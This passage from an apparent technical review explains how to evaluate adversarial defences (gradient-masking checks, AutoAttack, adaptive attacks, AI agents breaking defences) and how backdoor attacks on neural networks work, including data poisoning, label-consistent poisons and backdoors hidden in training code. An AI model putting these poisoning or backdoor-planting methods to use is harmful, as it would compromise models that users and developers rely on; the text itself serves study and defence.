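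**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that randomly resize the image, add noise or switch off parts of the network. A gradient computed on one random draw may point in the wrong direction for the next. Expectation over transformation addresses this by averaging the gradient over many draws at each step. Averaging 20 independent draws cuts the random error to about 22% of the error from a single draw.

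**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs the image through a long loop before classifying it, for example to clean it. Over 100 passes, a gradient that shrinks by 10% each time falls to about 0.003% of its original size, while one that grows by 10% each time reaches nearly 14,000 times its original size. Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

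They used these techniques to reduce the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%, at the budgets the original papers had chosen. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of those papers added. The seventh, a defence for MNIST, kept 55% accuracy. The two defences without obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and the other kept 15% at 0.015.

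### The checklist

When an attack fails, a tester should check the attack before concluding that the model is robust. The logit test below comes from Croce and Hein, the loss curve check from the guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, and the other checks from Athalye and colleagues.

| Check | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare FGSM with PGD | PGD breaks more images | PGD can correct its direction at every step |
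| Compare black-box with white-box attacks | White-box attacks break more images | A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack |
| Increase the budget in stages | Accuracy keeps falling, and reaches zero | Each larger box contains all the smaller ones |
| Try 100,000 random points around each surviving image | None of them fools the model | A gradient attack should find any weakness that chance can find |
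| Plot the loss against the number of steps | The curve levels off before the last step | If the loss is still rising, the attack stopped too early |
| Divide all logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 | Accuracy under attack stays the same | Scaling changes the cross-entropy gradient but not the label |

The budget test is especially useful because the highest possible accuracy can be calculated in advance. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. The model gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can be at most 10%. If the measured accuracy is 40%, the attack is faulty, whatever the model. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so accuracy should be zero.

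A defence called k-winners-take-all fails the black-box test. Tramèr and colleagues explain that it keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept. The predictions then change abruptly, and the gradient is useless for guiding an attack. The defence's developers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. When Croce and Hein tested it, one gradient-based attack left the accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, and two versions of PGD reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%.

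The logit test detects a different fault, in which almost every entry of the gradient is zero. Because of this fault, another CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy still had 79.67% accuracy under a version of PGD with cross-entropy loss. Its accuracy fell to 41.16% when the same attack used a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

A failed check shows that the attack needs work, but the model may not be weak. For example, Square Attack beats PGD on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, but only by two points. Passing every check does not prove robustness either. Athalye and colleagues caution that their warning signs may not cover every case of masking.

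### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein found that even evaluations meant to follow the published guidelines could overestimate robustness. They therefore combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune and counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. The last column shows why AutoAttack needs all four. For each attack, it gives the largest gap between a model's accuracy under that attack and its accuracy under the best of the four.

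| Attack | Method | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps of PGD with an automatic step size | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | The same, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes | Under 12 points |
| FAB | Gradient-based search for the smallest change that gives one of nine wrong labels | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Random search that uses only the model's scores, with 5,000 queries | 70 points |

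Auto-PGD begins with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole box. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far. At a budget of ε = 8/255, the step size can fall from 16/255 to 1/255 by step 70, which lets the attack explore widely first and refine its best result later.

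The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, corrects a weakness of the margin loss. It divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR = (highest wrong logit − correct logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For the cat picture with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the margin loss is −1.0 and the DLR loss is −1.0/1.9, or about −0.53. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the margin loss becomes −100 but the DLR loss stays at −0.53. When the attack changes the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and 0.1, the DLR loss rises to 0.13, which is positive because the model now predicts the wrong label.

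Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, most of which had relied on PGD or something weaker. It gave a lower accuracy than published for all but one model, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the developers had obtained with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

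These corrections also changed which defences looked best. One CIFAR-10 network had a published accuracy of 66.9%, far above that of the network by Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 26.93%, while the Mądry network kept 44.04%. The choice of loss could matter even more than the step size. A third network had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% with the DLR loss, at the same budget.

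Randomized defences needed a modified version of the attack that averages 20 gradients at each step. Under this version, accuracy was lower than published in all nine cases, and by more than ten points in seven.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Later work supports their caution. In *Auto-ART*, a review and testing toolkit, Talluri (2026) describes an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It was designed for cases where the gradient of one term in the loss dominates that of the other. He also reports that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some settings of the batch size and learning rate. Defences that clean images with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, looked robust until testers computed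 the gradients correctly.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one the tester designs for a particular defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They selected thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Their own attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence, and left most no more robust than a baseline model without the defence.

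The tools for breaking these defences already existed, so Tramèr and colleagues blame how people had used the tools. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack that defeated an earlier defence, without considering how to change it for their own. Their attacks were also often more complicated than necessary. Tramèr and colleagues started with gradient descent on the whole defence and added parts only when this failed. They studied the code, looked for the one or two components the defence depended on, and chose a loss to target them. If the attack failed, they used the result to form a new hypothesis.

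An attack can fail because its loss is poorly chosen. Suppose a defence combines a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious images, and the attacker maximizes the sum of two terms, one for fooling the classifier and one for evading the detector. The image with the highest sum may fool the classifier by a huge margin while the detector still catches it, in which case even a perfect optimizer would fail. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Against a detector, the attacker can instead pick an ordinary image from another class and alter the attacked image until the network's internal features match those of the ordinary one, which leaves little unusual for the detector to find.

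They also looked at defences that combine adversarial training with another technique. Many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the other technique weakens the attack that generates the training examples, the network trains on examples that are too easy.

Adaptive attacks take much more work than AutoAttack, and their results depend on the tester's skill. RobustBench, which ranks more than 120 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, argues that robustness can mostly be estimated without adaptive attacks if the benchmark restricts the kinds of model it accepts. It still invites adaptive results and lists the lowest accuracy known for each model. For example, MeanSparse, which adds a feature-filtering step to the leading CIFAR-10 network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the original network. RobustBench lists it second because Auto-PGD with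 BPDA reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

The leading CIFAR-10 network, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024, correctly classifies 73.71% of attacked images at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and 93.68% of clean ones. It was still first in June 2026, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the leaderboard positions of several defences. That paper used only a quarter of the test images to save computing time, and its accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's. Small differences between papers can therefore come from the test rather than the defence.

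Under AutoAttack, accuracy at about this budget has risen from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network to nearly 74% for the leading network. That network still gets more than a quarter of attacked images wrong, over four times its error rate on clean images. Its clean accuracy is also nearly six points below the 99.44% that *VanillaBench* (2026) uses as its reference for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 models. Some of that difference comes from architecture, but *VanillaBench* still finds a substantial loss when it compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture.

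ImageNet results usually use an L∞ budget of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ImageNet network. These figures are a historical baseline, not the current record.

### AI agents that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this claim with AI agents. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences, most of them in untidy research code, and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a budget, and must return altered images. It breaks a defence if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

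The agents worked through four stages similar to those a human tester would follow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best single model in the first round of tests, and the table shows how many of the 51 research defences it took through each stage.

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class scores | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through the defence | 22 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 |
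| Make PGD work | 11 |

Many attempts ended before the agent had attacked anything, often because of awkward or outdated code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Gradient masking stopped many of the other attempts. In one case, the agent invented a gradient for a component that had no derivative, and the gradient returned the sum of the pixels. This let the code run but gave the attack no useful direction. The agent never found a fix when a masked gradient led PGD in the wrong direction.

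The results improved within months. In the final version of the paper, from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that a group of agents together broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defences, compared with about 21% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are best treated as a minimum for what agents can do. A success in the benchmark is not always a definitive break, because some implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

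Agents can also invent attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agent-designed attacks on language models beat more than 30 published methods, and proposes that any defence should at least be tested against this kind of automated research.

### Two papers from 2026

Hummel and colleagues used FGSM and PGD to attack an ordinary MNIST network. Most of the checklist is unnecessary here, because PGD reduced accuracy almost to zero at the largest budget.

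Their paper also includes a simple defence that rounds each pixel to one of 16 grey levels. At ε = 0.15, it raised accuracy from 32.47% to 46.56%. But they made the attacked images for the undefended network and rounded them afterwards. The experiment therefore measures how many existing adversarial examples survive rounding, and an attacker who knew about the rounding could use BPDA to make better ones. Five random starts gave similar improvements, between 14.08 and 14.60 points. This shows that the measurement is stable, but not that the defence would withstand an adaptive attack. Hummel and colleagues present the defence only as an illustration.

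Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *E-SMAD*, make a stronger claim for a defence derived from defensive distillation. It trains three student networks on a teacher's outputs, with a different temperature for each class, and averages the students' logits. They tested it with FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, but not with AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for three ranges of temperature.

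| Attack | Teacher | Temperatures 2–11 | Temperatures 10–19 | Temperatures 20–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.8% | 87.8% | 63.3% | 34.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.5% | 99.6% | 69.9% | 40.5% |
| PGD | 99.5% | 99.9% | 94.9% | 88.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows suggest that much of the large gain in robustness that higher temperatures seem to give in the first two rows is gradient masking. The basic iterative method and PGD used the same budget, step size and number of steps, so the main difference should be PGD's random start. Yet at the highest temperatures PGD succeeded more than twice as often. Training at high temperatures probably produced very large logits, as it did in defensive distillation, and flattened the cross-entropy loss around the original images. A random start can move an image off the flat region.

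The attacks were also short, since ten steps of 0.01 cannot cross a box 0.2 wide. A better test would use more and longer steps, several restarts, and either the DLR loss or logits divided by about 25. AutoAttack would do most of this without tuning.

The Carlini-Wagner results are hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10 the attack always succeeded against the defence, but Naseem and colleagues do not report the distances between the original and adversarial images, which would show whether the defence made the attacker's task harder. On MNIST the attack succeeded on only 30.5% of images against the teacher and 30.9% against the defence. Such low rates suggest that the attack was poorly configured. It ran for at most 100 steps per value of c, while Carlini and Wagner allowed 10,000.

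On CIFAR-10, PGD at ε = 0.1 broke 88.7% of the images that the defended model had classified correctly, so robust accuracy at that budget is at most about 10%. The defence might do better at the usual budget of 8/255, which is less than a third as large, but the paper gives no result there. Naseem and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to PGD and Carlini-Wagner remains limited on CIFAR-10, but they conclude that their defence is the most robust of the four they compared because it had the lowest attack success rate in 8 of 12 tests. None of those eight tests used Carlini-Wagner, and six used FGSM or the basic iterative method, the two attacks that masking seems to have weakened most.

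Reporting these attacks is fine in itself. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also reports results for FGSM, PGD and a 30-step L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner, all at 8/255, but adds AutoAttack. Readers can then compare the model's accuracy with the RobustBench leaderboard and see how much of the apparent robustness remains under a stronger test.

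## How a backdoor attack differs, and why evasion attacks are the reference point

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for errors that a trained model already makes. A backdoor attacker adds a new error to the model and chooses its trigger in advance.

### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays someone else to train a network. The user chooses the architecture, supplies the training data, and accepts the network if it does well enough on held-out test images. The trainer can freely alter the data and training settings but must return weights that fit the user's architecture. He therefore cannot add a separate trigger detector, and the same network has to both classify images and detect the trigger.

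To plant the backdoor, the trainer copies some training images, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the label he wants. He then trains the network on the originals and the copies together, so it learns the ordinary task and also learns to give that label when the trigger is present.

On MNIST, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. In one version, the attacker trained the network to classify each triggered digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. A network trained without the backdoor misclassified 0.50% of clean digits. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of them and gave more than 99% of triggered digits the attacker's label. In another version, the trigger turned one chosen digit into one other. This worked for all 90 possible pairs, and the error on clean digits never rose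 by more than 0.17 percentage points.

The second experiment used photographs of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were pictures about the size of a Post-it note, placed at the bottom of the sign.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | – |
| Backdoor with yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
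| Backdoor with bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Backdoor with flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In the third experiment, a user downloads a backdoored US network and retrains it on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. For a network retrained from a US model without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The larger effect in the paper's abstract, an average drop of 25%, required a stronger backdoor. Gu and colleagues found neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20 before releasing the network. Accuracy on Swedish signs with the trigger then fell to 45.1%, 25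 points below that of the network without a backdoor. Clean accuracy also fell, to 68.3%, so this backdoor was easier to notice.

The backdoor survived partly because the user retrained only the last few layers, which left those neurons in place. This is a common way to reuse a network, but *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) reports that retraining all the layers virtually eliminates a basic backdoor.

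The 2017 method still works against a user who does not retrain. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training images, or about 150 of 50,000. The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 94.7%, the same as an unpoisoned network, and the attack success rate was 100%.

### A fifth pixel

The four-pixel classifier from the FGSM section can show why clean accuracy reveals nothing. Suppose its images have a fifth pixel, in a corner that is black in all clean data, so that its value is always 0. The score becomes

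s = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄ + w₅x₅ − 1

The gradient of the loss with respect to w₅ is proportional to x₅. In honest training x₅ is always 0, so w₅ never moves from its starting value, which is 0 here.

The attacker adds copies of positive images with the fifth pixel set to 1 and the label "negative". The loss on such a copy is log(1 + eˢ), and its gradient with respect to w₅ is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). This is always above zero, so every training step on a poisoned copy lowers w₅. Training on the copies also shifts the other weights, but training on the clean images counteracts this. Suppose training ends with w₅ = −6 and the other weights unchanged.

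| Image | Honest model's score | Backdoored model's score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The same image with the trigger | 0.7 | −5.3 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), the highest-scoring clean image | 5 | 5 |
| The same image with the trigger | 5 | −1 |

No clean image can score above 5, so the trigger turns every positive image negative. The two models give every clean image the same score, so testing on clean images cannot distinguish them, however large the test set.

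An evasion attacker facing the honest model has a harder task, because he must change pixels that already affect the score. The image with a score of 0.7 needs a change of 0.078 in each of the first four pixels. The image with a score of 5 needs a change of about 0.56 in each, which is more than half the range from black to white. The backdoor trigger is the same single pixel for both images.

### The two attacks point by point

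| Point | Evasion attack | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | After training | During training or before delivery, then again in use |
| What the attacker modifies | The input | The model, then usually the input |
| Access needed | The model's gradients, its outputs or a substitute model | The training data, training code or weights, then usually the input |
| Computation for each attacked input | From one backward pass (FGSM) to tens of thousands (Carlini-Wagner) | Almost none |
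| Change to the input | Computed for each image | Usually the same for every image |
| Effect on a clean copy of the model | The same error | Normally none |
| Who could prevent it | The developer, by training a more robust model | Whoever controls the data, code, training or delivery |

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) lists six ways a backdoor attacker can get access: the software used for training, an outsourced trainer, a pretrained model, the collection of data, training shared among many participants, and tampering after deployment. These differ greatly in difficulty, since a trainer controls everything, while somebody who slips images into a public dataset may never see the model.

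A backdoor attacker chooses the trigger, so he can pick one that is easy to make and that a camera will register from many angles. For this reason, Gao and colleagues consider backdoors more robust than adversarial examples to changes of viewpoint and lighting. Gu and colleagues compare their Post-it note trigger with an earlier attack that put stickers on stop signs to fool a network that had no backdoor. The pattern on those stickers had to exploit the network's existing weaknesses, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose something inconspicuous.

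Prevention also differs. Against evasion attacks, the developer can only try to make the model more robust, which so far works only in part. A user with trustworthy data, code and trainers would have no planted backdoor to worry about, but few users have all three.

Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". They expected backdoors to remain a threat even in models without those bugs, because networks are meant to recognize and respond to particular properties of an input.

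### Why evasion attacks are the reference point

If a network reads a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign, it may have a backdoor, or the sticker may have exposed an ordinary weakness. Evasion attacks cause the same error without tampering with the model, so they provide a baseline for how often a clean model fails. Only failures above that baseline are evidence of a backdoor.

Gu and colleagues made this comparison for the yellow square. Sticking it on the signs lowered an honestly trained network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. A network trained to misclassify every sign with the square had an accuracy of 1.3% on them. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from the backdoor, though the square itself causes some.

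Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, build the comparison into their definition of a backdoor. Write f for the honest model, f* for the backdoored one and t for the attacker's target class. Then three things should be true:

1. f* gives clean inputs their correct labels, with high probability.
2. f* gives triggered inputs the label t, with high probability.
3. f gives triggered inputs the label t only with low probability.

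Researchers commonly report clean accuracy and attack success rate, which cover the first two conditions. An adversarial perturbation that works on every image would satisfy both conditions even if f* were identical to f, and only the third condition rules this out.

Wang and Zhao checked it for ADBA, an earlier attack on knowledge distillation. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small "student" network to copy a large "teacher". The attacker publishes a backdoored teacher and hopes that the student inherits the backdoor. The table gives the attack success rates of ADBA's trigger and Wang and Zhao's trigger on teachers. ImageNet-50 is a set of 50 ImageNet classes.

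| Trigger | Dataset | Honest teacher | Backdoored teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| ADBA | ImageNet-50 | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| BackWeak | CIFAR-10 | 4.9% | 99.97% |
| BackWeak | ImageNet-50 | 5.8% | 99.9% |

On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger worked largely without a backdoor. It even worked better on one cleanly trained student (95.6%) than on the same kind of student trained by the backdoored teacher (91.6%). This is because ADBA optimizes its trigger to push any image into the target class, which is also how one makes an adversarial perturbation. On ImageNet-50, the trigger did depend on the backdoor, but the backdoor lowered the teacher's clean accuracy from 74.1% to 27.3%, which any user would notice.

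Wang and Zhao also optimize their trigger against a model without a backdoor, but stop pushing it towards the target class once its success rate on that model reaches a low limit. They then fine-tune the teacher on triggered images at about a hundredth of the normal learning rate. The trigger's high success rate after fine-tuning must therefore come mainly from the change to the model. Accuracy on clean images falls by less than three points on either dataset.

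Without a clean model for comparison, one can also make the opposite mistake and see a backdoor where there is none. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that models trained on clean data often contain "natural backdoors", weaknesses that nobody planted but that a fixed change to the input can exploit. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, warns that such weaknesses can make a clean model look tampered with. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) points out that even in a model with a backdoor, a successful perturbation may be unrelated to it. This complicates trigger inversion, which searches a suspect model for a small pattern that makes the model assign every input to one class.

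### Universal perturbations and patches

The contrast between a perturbation computed for each image and a fixed trigger breaks down for universal perturbations. A universal perturbation v is a single change, within a budget ε, that alters an unmodified model's label on most inputs:

P[ C(x + v) ≠ C(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ, with ‖v‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the share of inputs on which the change may fail. The attacker computes v once and can then add it to any image, as a backdoor attacker would add a trigger.

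Against the four-pixel classifier, FGSM makes the same change to every positive image, so the change is already universal in form. At ε = 0.1, it flips the classification of every positive image that scores below 0.9, unless clipping weakens it. A deep network's gradient varies from image to image, so an attacker has to search for a direction that works on many images.

An adversarial patch is a related attack that replaces only a small region of the image with a computed pattern. The pixels in that region can change by any amount, and an attacker can print the patch and put it in front of a camera. The patch looks very much like the sticker in BadNets.

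Gao and colleagues call such a patch a "ghost" backdoor, because it has a similar effect on a clean model, one that nobody has tampered with. They point out that an attacker can choose any trigger, while the model determines what a universal patch looks like. They also say a trigger usually has a much higher success rate, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong class. The ADBA result on CIFAR-10 is an exception, since its pattern sent 94.4% of images to the chosen class on a clean model, although the pattern was visually noticeable. A high success rate alone therefore cannot show that a pattern is a trigger, and testing the pattern on a clean model is more reliable.

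That test can also give an intermediate result. Wang and Zhao list several attacks that use universal perturbations, or patterns like them, as triggers. If such a pattern works on 40% of inputs to a clean model and 99% of inputs to a backdoored one, it is both an adversarial perturbation and a trigger, and the backdoor accounts for the 59-point difference.

### Triggers that change with the image

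*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) distinguishes static triggers from dynamic ones, which depend on the sample. According to *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), early attacks mostly used visible patches, and later ones introduced blended patterns, changes in the image's frequencies and triggers that depend on the input.

Tajalli and colleagues tested two backdoor attacks in which the attacker applies the same rule to every image, but the resulting pixel changes differ between images. WaNet slightly warps the image, and BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels. Rounding to the nearest tenth, for example, raises a pixel value of 0.58 and lowers one of 0.62. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, WaNet had a success rate of 98.5% and BppAttack 99.8%.

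These triggers are faint and spread over the whole image, so they look more like PGD perturbations than like a sticker. But the attacker doesn't compute a gradient when using them, and slight warping or rounding should have little effect on a network without the backdoor. They also seem harder to plant than a patch. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, BppAttack succeeded 4.7% of the time when 0.3% of the data was poisoned, compared with 94.0% for BadNets.

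A faint trigger can still leave clear traces in the model. Tajalli and colleagues looked for traces of ten backdoor attacks in the images, the network's internal features and its weights, and no family of attacks left consistently small traces in all three. WaNet and BppAttack barely changed the images but were easier to detect inside the network. An evasion attack doesn't change the weights, so it can leave traces only in the input and in the network's response to it.

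### Poisons made with PGD

An attacker can also use PGD to plant a backdoor. A weakness of BadNets is that most of its poisoned images are visibly mislabelled. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 such images among the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. To find them, they trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ranked the training set by its loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas 300 random images would include fewer than one on average.

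An attacker can keep every label correct by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, but this mostly fails. Even when Turner and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can recognize a bird by its shape, so training does little to make it associate a pattern in the corner with "bird".

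They therefore made the images harder to classify by running PGD against a separate, adversarially trained network to push each image away from its correct class. They then added the trigger and kept the correct label. The L2 budget was 300 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 1.18 on the 0-to-1 scale. All the images they inspected still matched their labels.

The five-pixel classifier shows why this helps. Suppose "negative" is the target class, and a correctly labelled negative image has a score of −3. If the attacker sets its fifth pixel to 1, the gradient with respect to w₅ is 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05. If PGD first raises the score to 2, the gradient is 0.88, so each training step lowers w₅ by almost 19 times as much.

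Poisoning 75 images, or 0.15% of the training set, produced an attack success rate above 50% for half of the classes. The attack had no apparent effect on clean accuracy, except when Turner and colleagues poisoned every image in the target class. The network then relied entirely on the trigger and failed to recognize that class without it.

Turner and colleagues also checked that the network was using the trigger as intended. During training, its loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger but stayed high without it. Random noise was a less reliable way than PGD to make images hard to classify. A little noise strengthened the attack, but a lot weakened it. They suggest that a heavily degraded image contains few features for the trigger to compete with, so the network learns only a weak link between trigger and label. PGD adds features of a wrong class, and the link has to be strong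 enough to override them.

An attack that uses PGD to poison training images is still a backdoor attack, because it changes the model, and a network trained on clean data would ignore the trigger. The attacker runs PGD before the victim's training begins and needs no gradient when using the trigger. The poisoned images are adversarial examples made on another model, and the attacker relies on transfer to make them difficult for the victim's network.

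Backdoor attacks that keep correct labels have since become stronger, but they are less dependable than those that mislabel the poisoned images. Tajalli and colleagues found that one correct-label attack, Narcissus, succeeded on 98.9% of CIFAR-10 images at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, but on only 33.1% for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. BadNets, which mislabels its poisoned images, reached 99.8% on CIFAR-100.

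### More access for the same effect?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, object to most earlier work on the grounds that planting a backdoor may be unnecessary if a universal perturbation can fool an unaltered model. An attacker who uses a pixel-pattern backdoor has to change both the model and the input, but gets the same result as one who changes only the input. The paper compares two forms of evasion attack with three ways of planting a backdoor.

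| | Ordinary adversarial example | Universal perturbation | Backdoor by poisoned data | Backdoor by altering the model | Backdoor by altering training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least access needed | Black-box, or none if untargeted | Black-box | Change data | Change model | Change code |
| Modifies the model | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker must alter the input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always |
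| Small pattern that works on all inputs | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complex behaviour | Limited | No | No | No | Yes |

The last column describes the paper's own attack. The attacker hides it in the code that computes the loss, for example in an open-source library. During training, this code creates inputs that contain the backdoor trigger and adds a second loss for them. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model.

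They reply that backdoors can do things that universal perturbations cannot, such as use a much smaller trigger. In one backdoored ImageNet network, altering a single pixel made the network label 99% of images "hen", while the backdoor reduced accuracy on ordinary images only from 69.1% to 68.9%.

Backdoors can also produce more complex behaviour than one fixed wrong label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network to read handwritten two-digit numbers and gave it two triggers. One made it add the digits and the other made it multiply them, so it read 73 as 10 or 21. Each trigger worked about 95% of the time, and the network still read 96% of numbers correctly when no trigger was present. Another network counted the faces in a photograph, but with the trigger it identified four particular people with 62% accuracy. Evasion attacks can also make a network perform a different task, but the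 example Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite needs a perturbation that covers almost 90% of the image.

Sometimes a backdoor attacker doesn't need to change the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov backdoored a classifier of film reviews so that it labelled 98% of reviews mentioning the director Ed Wood as positive, compared with 53% for the model without the backdoor. Anybody who writes such a review sets off the backdoor without knowing it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack targets the training code, but they cite two attacks of other kinds in which the trigger also occurs in ordinary inputs.

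The objection is strongest against a malicious trainer like the one in BadNets. He has the weights, so he could deliver an honest network, compute an adversarial patch for it and leave no evidence of tampering. The only drawbacks are that he couldn't choose the patch's pattern, and that it would be larger and somewhat less reliable than a backdoor trigger. The objection is weaker against someone who poisons public data. Goldblum and colleagues note that a basic backdoor works on different models trained on the same poisoned data, so this attacker doesn't need the model's gradients or outputs. Unlike an evasion attacker, he needs a way to add training data. If a company keeps its model private but trains it on images from the web, adding images may be easier than querying the model.

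### Attacking the input and the model together

Pang, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, treat both attacks as special cases of one problem:

min over θ of E [ min over x of L(x, t, θ) ]

Here L is the loss for the attacker's target class t. The attacker may move each input x at most ε from the original, and may also change the weights θ as long as the model's predictions on other inputs change by no more than δ on average. If δ is 0, the attacker can change only the input, which gives an evasion attack. If ε is 0, the attacker can change only the model, which gives a poisoning attack that makes the model misclassify chosen inputs without a trigger. In a backdoor attack, the attacker may change both, but must apply the same change to every input and use the same target class for all of them.

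An attacker wants the attack to succeed, the input to stay close to the original, and the model's other predictions to stay the same. Pang and colleagues call these aims efficacy, fidelity and specificity. They point out that an attacker cannot fully achieve all three, because a successful attack has to change either the input or the model's other predictions.

For a linear classifier, a line of algebra shows what he gains by changing both. If he adds u to the weights and δ to the input (δ now stands for the change to the input, as in earlier sections), the score becomes

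(w + u)·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ + u·x + u·δ

w·δ is the effect of an evasion attack, and u·x is the effect of changing only the model. u·δ appears only when the attacker changes both the model and the input. In the five-pixel backdoor, w·δ is 0 because the fifth pixel has zero weight in the honest model, and u·x is 0 because that pixel is 0 in clean images, so the entire drop of 6 comes from u·δ.

Pang and colleagues looked for a similar effect in deep networks. Their method alternates between a PGD step on the input and retraining the model on a mixture of ordinary data and the altered input. On a set of skin-lesion photographs, they limited the input change to a fifth of what a pure evasion attack needed, and the damage to other predictions to a fifth of what pure poisoning caused. Within those limits, evasion alone gave the target class a probability of about 0.25, poisoning alone about 0.4,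 and the joint attack more than 0.8.

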